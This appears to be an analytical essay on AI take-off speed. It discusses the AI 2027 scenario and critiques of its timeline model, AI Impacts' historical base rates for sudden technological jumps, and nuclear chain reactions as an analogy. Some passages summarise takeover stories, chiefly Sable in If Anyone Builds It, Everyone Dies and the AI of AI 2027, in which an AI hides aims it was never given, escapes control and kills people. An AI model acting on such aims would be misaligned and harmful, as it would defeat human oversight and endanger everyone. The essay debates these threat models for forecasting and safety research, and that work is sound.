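The take-off in AI 2027 lasts less than a year, from automated coding to superintelligence, but it is largely continuous. OpenBrain's AI is first a useful assistant, then an automated programmer, then an automated researcher, and each version helps to build the next. No single invention accounts for the whole advance. Lifland also thinks the time horizon would rise continuously, climbing more and more steeply before it became infinite. By Christiano's economic test, the scenario would probably still be a fast take-off, because robot factories begin to multiply only in 2028, after superintelligence exists.

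People in the story get warnings. They learn of the sabotage, argue about it in public and hold a vote. But their Chinese rivals are only a few months behind, so they have very little time to find the cause, fix it and check that the repair works. Lifland puts the point of no return at the end of 2027, two years before anybody dies. The AI spends those two years acquiring robots, power stations and chip factories, so that it can manage without people. If a take-off went like this, gradualists would be right about the shape of the curve, but people would see no great harm until it was too late to correct their mistakes.

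### Criticism of the timeline model

The best-known technical criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025). The model is about 300 lines of code, and titotal found its case for accelerating doublings weak. *The practical value of flawed models* recounts that the critique also revealed a mismatch between the publicly shown curve and the one in the simulations. In titotal's view, people should not base life decisions on a model with so little theory or testing behind it.

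Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved his median for the superhuman coder from 2027 to 2029 by the first method and from 2028 to 2030 by the second. In December, Lifland and Jurkovic reported another error, in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. If AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, the code was meant to give about 1.9 at the halfway point, but it gave about 3.1. The mistake shifted the median by about nine months.

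The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that the alternative to a rough model is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. It compares the project's work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course. This is a good defence of publishing the model, since critics could find its faults only because it was public, but a weaker defence of the dates, which depend so much on one guess about how fast the doublings shorten. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead themselves listed this among the method's "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, along with doubts about whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding.

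Their later forecasts moved in both directions. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), which the project released that December, predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecast it replaced. Three months later, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How AI 2027 compares with events

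In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 of their own numerical predictions and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. A simple average of the 15 gives 75 per cent, but nearly half concern computing power, so they preferred to average by category. In July they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent as more data came in.

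| Prediction in AI 2027 | Date given | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software | Mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent, and 81 per cent by the end of the year | Extrapolation |
| The leading company has yearly revenue of $18 billion | 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Extrapolation |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this by October 2025 | Extrapolation |
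| AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Probably ahead of schedule at one company, Anthropic | Start of the feedback loop |
| AI automates coding, then becomes superintelligent | March and December 2027 | Not yet due | Take-off, untested |

The faulty graph makes one important prediction hard to assess, because the result depends on which curve counts as the prediction. By early 2026 the time horizon was growing at 66 per cent of the pace on the published curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

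The prediction most closely related to take-off looked poor in February. The project estimated that AI was adding only 17 per cent as much speed to AI research as it did in the scenario at that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that AI was helping much less in early 2025 than they first thought, so their figures for the end of the year were close to the scenario's starting figures.

By November they had changed their minds. METR had sent researchers into Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying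 the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8), which put Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027. The 1.7 figure covers all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power, so it represents a larger effect than the same speed-up in software research alone.

Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow the work. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over its entire human research staff. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

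The evidence for this reversal is hard to check. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of it was open to several interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, AI multiplies the pace by only about 1.2. Anthropic is also only one company, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the update, agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mowshowitz worried that some people were starting to expect superintelligence in 2027.

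Accurate predictions for the first two years would be weak evidence for those for the third. Revenue and test scores can follow their trends whether or not AI later improves itself to superintelligence within months. The speed-up at Anthropic is more relevant because the feedback loop has to begin with something like it, but the speed-up could level off as the remaining work becomes harder to automate.

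### Sable and the "unfalsifiable stories" dispute

One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that develops aims its makers never chose, hides them, escapes their control and eventually brings about human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possible routes and do not expect events to follow it. They claim to know only how a contest with a superintelligence would end, much as a spectator can expect a chess program to beat an amateur without predicting its moves. The story can make such a defeat easier to imagine, but the reasons for expecting one have to come from the rest of the book.

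Their main argument has two premises. The first is that present training methods give an AI preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly differ from ours. The second is that engineers can test their ideas only "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, but the ideas must work on the first critical try "after", when it could kill everyone if it tried.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that parables take the place of evidence for these premises. They run Mechanize, a company that works to automate jobs. In the chapter on AI motives, they counted about 800 words of conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an invented AI company, but found almost no research on real systems. They think that a theory about how training shapes an AI should make predictions about existing AIs, and that otherwise no observation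 could count against it. They do not demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

They also see no sharp line to expect between the time before AI could take over the world and the time after. Microsoft can resist outside control to some extent but could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can notice faults and correct them. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

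A LessWrong user called S.K. answered the essay point by point. S.K. regrets Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphor but thinks the argument survives without it, and treats the chapters about Sable as an account of how an AI might win. S.K. argues that today's AIs could neither survive alone nor take over, so they would gain nothing by trying, and their peaceful behaviour is weak evidence about stronger AIs. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, similarly argued that if a behaviour would emerge only in very capable systems, its absence from weaker ones doesn't refute the argument that it will emerge.

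The two sides disagree even about incidents that have already happened. In 2025 the chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues call this human behaviour, because Hitler was human. S.K. calls it alien, because hardly anyone would act like that just because they were told not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien, so the incident can't settle the disagreement.

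Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case about correction. The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is real evidence that people can fix faults in systems that are unable to resist correction. But it doesn't show how long AI would stay in the middle stage, where it could resist a little but not win, or whether lessons from that stage would apply later. In AI 2027 the stage lasts only months. The charge of unfalsifiability also only partly applies to AI 2027, because its AI develops its own aims in dated steps that people could look for.

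### What writing a scenario can reveal

AI 2027 includes a slowdown that turns out well, but this depends on the first repair to the AI happening to work. Lifland and his colleagues wanted a version that would turn out well even if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but he told AXRP that every attempt needed political assumptions they couldn't believe. Their failure doesn't prove that no such course exists, but a more hopeful forecaster would have to defend the assumption that governments and companies could agree on a long delay.

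The team has also run more than thirty tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people act out the events. Each begins in April 2027, the last point in the story that the team considers "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In some games governments leave everything to the leading company, in some China invades Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war. The results depend on what the players find plausible, so they can't show how often each outcome would happen in reality, but their range is a good reason not to treat the two published endings as the only possible ones.

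A realistic story also has to contain some improbable events. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. An author who always chose the most likely development would never include it, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52 per cent. Including one makes the story more realistic, even though that event remains very unlikely in the month the author picks. Similarly, AI 2027 deliberately gives its AI one specific set of aims, though Lifland recalls giving that set a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

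Because of the conjunction fallacy, such details may still make the story easier to believe. Lifland thinks Alexander's lively rewriting was a very large part of AI 2027's success with readers, but the rewriting did not make superintelligence in 2027 any more likely.

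## Counting sudden jumps in the history of technology

Scenario writers decide when technology leaps ahead, so their stories can't show how often it has done so in reality. Historical records can give at least a rough answer. AI Impacts (2015), a research project whose founders came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, collected such records to find a base rate for sudden jumps, meaning how often they have happened in other technologies, as a starting point for estimates about AI. The project first published the collection in February 2015 and last updated it in 2021.

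### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of inventions or trends that might have involved a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked readers, friends and users of Facebook and Quora, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. They also offered rewards, ranging from $50 to $500 for a strong example according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*.

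They then looked for measures with usable historical data. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a 1793 machine that removes seeds from cotton, the measure could be the weight of cotton one person cleaned in a day or the cost of cleaning it. They set aside suggestions for which they found no data and ignored measures that nobody tries to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They ended up with 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

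For each new record in a trend, the researchers calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new machine takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Because of the subtraction, a trend that stalls for a century and then catches up shows no jump.

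Many technologies improve by a steady percentage instead of a fixed amount. The calculation then uses logarithms:

jump in years = ln(new record ÷ old record) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate) − years since the old record

If a measure grows by 2 per cent a year and a new design triples it, the step equals ln 3 ÷ ln 1.02, or about 55 years of progress. If the old record is five years old, the jump is about 50 years, because five years of progress were already expected. AI Impacts called a jump moderate if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100.

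The earlier growth rate matters as much as the size of the step. At 20 per cent a year, the same tripling equals only six years of progress and doesn't count as a jump. On a measure that doubles every year, even a thousandfold step equals only ten years of progress. Some measures of AI have been doubling faster than that, so even an astonishing advance might not reach the lower threshold.

Finally, a researcher judged whether the earlier records formed a clear trend and the new one clearly broke it. If so, the jump was "robust". This test excluded many apparent jumps in patchy data. For example, the researchers had figures for European book production only once every fifty or a hundred years, so a point in that series could easily be a century ahead of the best guess.

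### Ten large, robust jumps

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The investigation found 88 jumps in all, caused by 63 events, but only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) discusses each of the ten.

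| Event | Measure | Change | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | From about 13 to 62.5 metres | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | More than five times as heavy | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | From over a week to a few hours | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same | A faster cable that lasted | 1,335 |
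| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | A shell reached about 42 kilometres | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | About four times the record for liners | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 500 metres longer | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | From about 2 to 4,500 times that of TNT | About 7,000 |
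| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | From 288 to about 10,000 knots | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | From about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 140 |

Four of the ten events made it faster to get something across the Atlantic. In two of them, a technology had been improving steadily but produced a sudden jump once it could make the crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed ocean liners first averaged around 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a sudden jump. But aeroplanes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles until 1919, and by then they were far faster than ships. The other jump came from missiles that are unpowered for most of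 their flight, which have to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace notes that anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump.

Jumps were most common on measures that only partly reflect what people want from a technology. AI Impacts classed 16 trends, including the size of ships and the height of buildings, as product features, and these had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six other trends, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, were closer to the purpose of the activity. They had two jumps, neither large. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth where many people are competing to improve something. The German army built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians, and accepted poor accuracy and a small shell in return for its enormous range. Still, six trends are not many, and measures close to what people value are the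 hardest to reconstruct, so the researchers may have missed some jumps.

An invention can be very important without causing a jump. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Whitney's cotton gin probably caused a moderate jump, but the earlier records are too doubtful to be sure. With the printing press, the clearest change was in the growth rate of book production, which had been doubling every 104 years and afterwards doubled every 43.

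Changes of pace like this often came with jumps. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She warns that somebody should check the pattern before relying on it. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, rather than time to absorb a single shock.

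### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. It displaced 32,160 tons, while the heaviest British warship before it, the *Duke of Wellington* of 1852, displaced 5,829. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses warships for comparison because it has no long data series for ships in general. This is probably fair, since the largest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. By this comparison, the *Great Eastern* was 407 years ahead of the earlier trend, or 416 years by an older measure based on cargo capacity.

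These numbers are so high because the formula compares the jump with a slow earlier trend. The new ship was 5.5 times as heavy as the old record, and ln 5.5 is about 1.7. For the formula to give 407 years, on top of the six that had passed since 1852, warships must have been growing by only about 0.4 per cent a year. If the trend starts in 1804, when the record was 4,200 tons, the growth rate is nearly 0.7 per cent a year, and the jump shrinks to about 244 years.

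The jump almost disappears on a different kind of curve. Warships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date, fits the records well. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. It couldn't have been much further ahead, because the curve for cargo capacity reaches infinity in about 1869. Ships didn't become infinitely large, so the curve must have failed soon afterwards. But anyone who expects AI to follow such a curve, as Lifland does for time horizons, could see an enormous advance and still record hardly any jump.

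Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who studied the *Great Eastern* independently in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, estimated that it was about 40 years ahead of its time. The ship was 211 metres long, almost twice the length of earlier ships, and no passenger ship was longer until 1899. His figure is lower than AI Impacts' mainly because he counted how long other shipbuilders took to catch up, while AI Impacts counted how long the old trend would have taken to reach the same size. Ships were growing faster by then, so shipbuilders caught up much sooner than the old trend implied.

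The jump did little for the shipping business. There weren't enough passengers to the Far East to fill the ship, so the owners ran it across the Atlantic, where it couldn't compete with faster vessels. According to Grace, its cargo holds were never full. The owners had hoped to earn $700,000 from their American venture but took in $120,000, with overheads of $72,000 and interest of $5,000 a day. When a rock tore open the hull, no dry dock in the United States was large enough for the repair.

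Other companies went on building smaller ships for decades. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *Great Eastern* at 18,915 gross tons, a measure of the space inside a ship. The *City of Paris* of 1889 was 10,499 and the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897 was 14,349. The *Great Eastern* was eventually used to lay the telegraph cable of 1866, but that job may not have required such a large ship, since other ships had laid the cable of 1858. A system can therefore be centuries ahead on a technical measure and have little effect on the market, though it could still do harm even if customers have no use for it.

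### How the base rate depends on what one counts

AI Impacts' data give very different answers to the question of how often large, robust jumps happen.

| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Case studies | 9 of 21 (43 per cent) include at least one |
| Trends | 12 of 38 (32 per cent) include at least one |
| New data points in a trend | 1.4 per cent are such jumps |
| Progress in a trend | 14 per cent comes from such jumps |
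| Years | 0.1 per cent chance in each trend each year |

A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent comes to about 1 per cent over a decade and nearly 10 per cent over a century, which makes a jump in AI look unlikely in the near future. But the average may understate the modern rate, because most of the jumps happened after 1800 and some of the trends go back thousands of years. The figure for the share of progress is also more relevant than the yearly chance if AI advances as much in ten years as other technologies did in a century, because it then has as many opportunities to jump in a decade as they had in a century.

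AI Impacts describes its results as at best a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The researchers had asked people for examples of sudden jumps, so they found more than they would have in a random sample. Similarly, if doctors examine only people who complain of chest pain, they can't tell how common heart disease is in the general population, but they can be fairly sure it is less common than among their patients. The bound is loose because the researchers followed some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps at other times.

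To get a sample without this bias, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list covering the history of technology and judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia entry. He thought that 19 had involved a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big (24 per cent of the sample) and guessed that about a third of those, or about 8 per cent of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

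Sempere's method covers technologies with no good data, but it depends heavily on his own judgement. Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, rates the Wright brothers' work as a big jump because he judges them more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers. AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, a moderate one in 1956. The two findings are compatible because the Wright brothers had no earlier record for powered flight to beat, and AI Impacts measures a jump only when a trend has at least two earlier data points.

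When Sempere published his estimate, one reader objected that with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from, people can find a smooth curve behind anything, including the Industrial Revolution or a pandemic. The reader thought it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for the large groups that had to respond to it. European ships may have improved smoothly, for example, but the change was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not gone looking for smooth curves. He counted radar as a jump, even though it went through several versions in the Second World War, because it improved so fast that German submarines lost much of their effectiveness.

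A member of AI Impacts pointed out that the 32 per cent is the share of promising trends that turned out to contain a large, robust jump, whereas Sempere's 24 per cent is closer to the share of all technologies that look promising, so one can combine them. The two lists overlapped on eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of these as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. Three-sevenths of 24 per cent is about 10 per cent, close to Sempere's guess. Eight cases are too few for the agreement to mean much, but it is somewhat reassuring that a different method didn't give a very different answer.

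Sempere also estimated the yearly chance of a big jump. On average, the first one came 88 years after 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. From this he inferred a chance of about 1 per cent a year for technologies that have such a jump at some point, and about 0.1 per cent a year for technologies in general. For AI, he raised the figures to a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does, 2 per cent a year. He admitted that he had no principled way of making this adjustment.

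During a follow-up to the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used 5 per cent as a starting estimate, supposing that one technology in twenty had suddenly made a huge difference to the world. Sempere commented that his own rate for big jumps was much higher, and gave examples in which a fairly simple physical trick had greatly improved a technology, such as the Bessemer process for making steel. But a big jump in a technology need not suddenly affect the whole world, so his 24 per cent doesn't directly contradict the 5 per cent.

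### Why AI Impacts thought AI was not a special case

A base rate for all technology is only a starting point, because AI might be unusually likely to advance suddenly. In 2018 AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examined eleven arguments that this is so for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The article found none of them convincing enough to raise the odds much above an "extremely low base rate", though it treated the question as open.

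One argument for a sudden take-off is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, and that whoever finds it will suddenly have a far better machine. The article's answer is that people have discovered many simple ideas before, yet jumps have been rare. To support the argument, someone would have to show that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

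Another argument for a sudden take-off is that software is easy to copy, so a company with one human-level AI could soon run a huge number of them. But this is true of every program. When somebody writes a better audio player, millions of people can install it at once, yet little changes because they already have one that is nearly as good. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but it can't create one if slightly worse AI is already widespread.

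A stronger argument is that uneven skills could cause a jump. To replace a human driver, a car needs to match people at every part of driving, and by the time its weakest skill is good enough, its others may be far better than human. The article's reply was that machines often take over from something else without causing a jump, and that people can use a machine's strengths before it is ready to work alone. This reply was open to revision if such jumps turned out to be common elsewhere. The transatlantic flight of 1919, which Grace described two years after the article, fits the argument well. Aeroplanes were already fast and lacked only range, and people could not use that speed to cross the Atlantic until the range was sufficient. One or two cases don't show that such jumps are common, but the reply is weaker than it was in 2018.

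The article also considered whether smooth technical progress might bring a sudden gain in usefulness. In its example, guns become a hundred times as useful if their bullets travel just over 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. This assumes that people can foresee the threshold and reach it sooner by spending more. The argument is also less reassuring about safety than about economics, because an AI able to overpower human defences would be dangerous even if it were very expensive to run.

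The article gave similar answers to the arguments from self-improvement and from the difference between humans and other apes. The low base rate it relied on was less well supported. At the time, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 it had found many more, and Grace wrote that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". The article's criticisms of each argument may still be right, but they leave us with a base rate that is higher than it assumed.

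### Measures, money and the choice of comparison

The size of a jump often depends on which measure or trend an analyst chooses. The George Washington Bridge is on the list of ten partly because of the trend chosen. Korzekwa (2020) notes in *Description vs simulated prediction* that the longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. At that rate, the bridge's extra 500 metres would have taken more than a century. But if spans grew by a steady percentage between those dates, about 1.1 per cent a year, the bridge was only about 54 years early and the jump was moderate. The telegraph cable of 1858 was a jump of two thousand years for a short message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

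AI Impacts tried to limit this freedom by choosing measures that people naturally care about. In a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Grace explained that she was usually thinking of one system doing much better than the previous one, not of sudden changes while a single system is learning. These rules help less with AI than with ships and bridges, whose purposes are well known, if Yudkowsky is right that people may not recognise the important measure until afterwards. There may also be several abilities that would each be dangerous if they jumped. If ten such abilities each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of jumping in a given year, the chance of at least one jump that year would be about 1 per cent.

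This makes the base rate less certain, but it doesn't show that jumps are likely. An analyst can also create a jump by choosing an obscure measure, so being free to choose the measure helps both sides.

Money can also cause a jump without any new discovery. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because Brunel thought it was a good idea and found people to pay for it. The American businessman Cyrus Field led every attempt to lay the first Atlantic cables, and the eight-year wait for the second was mostly due to a lack of support. Nuclear weapons followed a sudden, very large increase in spending. A trend fitted to years of modest budgets is a poor guide to what somebody could build with a vast budget.

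In the discussion of Sempere's estimate, Shah argued that a project that far outspent its rivals was unlikely to produce a large jump in AI. He imagined a secret American project that cost a trillion dollars when ordinary projects cost about 100 million, or 10,000 times as much. Since the computing power used in the largest projects had been growing more than tenfold a year, the secret project would be just under four years ahead, which is too little to count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard. The arithmetic is right, but measuring jumps in years can understate the danger if the secret project could do irreversible harm during its lead. The argument does show that where spending is already growing very fast, a rich newcomer gains less time by outspending everyone else.

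Records for building height show that demand can also matter more than technology when progress stalls. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) concluded that building height hardly followed the underlying technology, but expected AI to follow it more closely because its dangerous abilities are worth much more than a tall building. The post itself finds that the first version of a technology almost always has very little practical value, and that the technology then improves very quickly. This favours the gradualists if people notice the poor first version, though they might not have long to prepare.

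The most basic objection is that AI may not belong with ships and bridges. Statisticians call the group of cases used to calculate a base rate the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effect on work, and fifty years of computing for the way it spreads. This is sensible when each comparison answers a different question, but anyone estimating the probability of a jump must decide how much weight to give each one. The weights affect the estimate because nuclear explosives were a sudden jump, while personal computers improved gradually.

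In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky said he did not think bridge lengths were relevant to the question. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared using a general base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not have a certain book because most shops don't sell books. He argued that humans have already used general intelligence to take over the world, so someone who wants to know what a machine with general intelligence could do should study intelligence rather than the history of steam engines.

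Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that the history can be useful even if bridges and minds have nothing in common. It also contains evidence about people, including how rarely they make great leaps of insight and how easily they exaggerate the difference between a new technology and an old one. This is a good reason to keep the base rate as a starting point. Bensinger answered that such lessons would have been nearly useless to someone in 1800 who wanted to know how powerful a nuclear bomb would be, and that even a little physics would have helped more.

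Shah agreed that one should move away from the base rate after learning something important about a technology, such as that a bomb relies on new physics. But he didn't think human-level AI would differ in kind from existing AI, any more than a bridge becomes something new when it passes ten metres. Bensinger accepted that AI might arrive through a long series of slightly weaker systems, but said the evidence for this would have to come from computer science and the study of human thought.

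## Nuclear weapons: a sudden jump after years of preparation

Even gradualists accept that the atomic bomb was a sudden jump. It was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power for a given weight, one of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found. How relevant it is to AI depends on what caused it. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and nuclear chain reactions die out below a certain threshold. Only the threshold has an obvious counterpart in arguments about AI, though people often treat the two facts as one.

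### From fission to the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Szilard had just read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard realised that if a neutron could split an atom, and the atom released two more neutrons, the process would multiply. He knew of no atom that did this. In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom. After the news came out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week.

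The bomb took another six and a half years. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs, and separating it took more than half of the American budget. The alternative was plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium. Over the first three years the United States spent $15 million, and the head of its uranium committee filed away a British report on how to build a bomb without showing it to his scientists. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves took charge, and over the next three years the country spent $1.8 billion. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people, almost one American in a thousand.

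Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The first test explosion, called Trinity, followed in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later.

### The threshold in a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape, some are absorbed by other materials, and some split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to k fissions in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and kⁿ after n generations. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

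Small differences in k matter because there are so many generations. If 1,000 atoms split at the start, only two or three split in the ten-thousandth generation when k is 0.9994, but about 400,000 split when k is 1.0006.

Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a university sports ground. Yudkowsky (2008) describes the experiment in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With 57 layers in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each early step, the radiation rose and levelled off, as Fermi expected. Before the last step, he announced that this time it would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

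Fermi could predict this because the neutron readings from a pile rise measurably as it approaches the threshold. Below the threshold, each stray neutron starts a chain that eventually dies out, with an average length of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − k). This comes to 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone who knows the formula can use the rising readings to work out where the threshold lies. Without it, an observer would have seen only pile after pile settle at a steady level, and might have expected the next to do the same.

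The reactor was controllable only because some neutrons appear late. Most appear at once and, in a graphite pile, cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. When k is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the radiation would have doubled roughly every second if all the neutrons had appeared at once. But fragments of the split atoms release about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons seconds or even a minute later. Fermi's reaction couldn't grow without these delayed neutrons, which slowed its growth enough to give his team time to push the rods back in.

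If k had reached about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction alone. At 1.02, the radiation would have increased more than 500,000-fold in a second if the pile had survived the heat. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stresses how narrow this margin was. The pile had no containment building and stood in the middle of a large city. Its safety depended almost entirely on Fermi's understanding of the physics.

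A bomb's chain reaction has to grow much faster than a reactor's. If every fission causes two more, one fission becomes more than 10²⁰ in 67 generations. In Fermi's reactor, where each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, this would take about 77,000 generations. A bomb has to complete its generations before the heat drives the uranium apart, so it uses fast neutrons and brings the material together very quickly.

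### Energy, cost and the size of the jump

The threshold accounts for very little of the 7,000-year jump. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) points out that ordinary explosives also work by chain reactions. But nuclear fuels hold roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy by weight as chemical ones, with nothing in between. Even if bombs had improved steadily from the discovery of fission to Trinity, each year's progress would have equaled about a thousand years at the old rate.

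A nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, which helps to explain why the first bomb wasn't a weak one. As Grace (2015) notes in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the first jet-propelled cars to beat the speed record beat it only slightly, and one could imagine a first atomic bomb that was barely better than TNT. A reader objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of about ten tons of TNT. Not every nuclear weapon has to be huge, then, but the Davy Crockett was small enough for a few soldiers to carry and fire, so for its weight it was still far more powerful than any chemical explosive.

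The jump disappears if one compares explosives by cost instead of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares the cost, in 2014 dollars, of releasing as much energy as a ton of TNT.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| One additional atomic bomb, 1946 | $16,800 |
| All atomic bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
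| American weapons planned in 2013 | About $400 |

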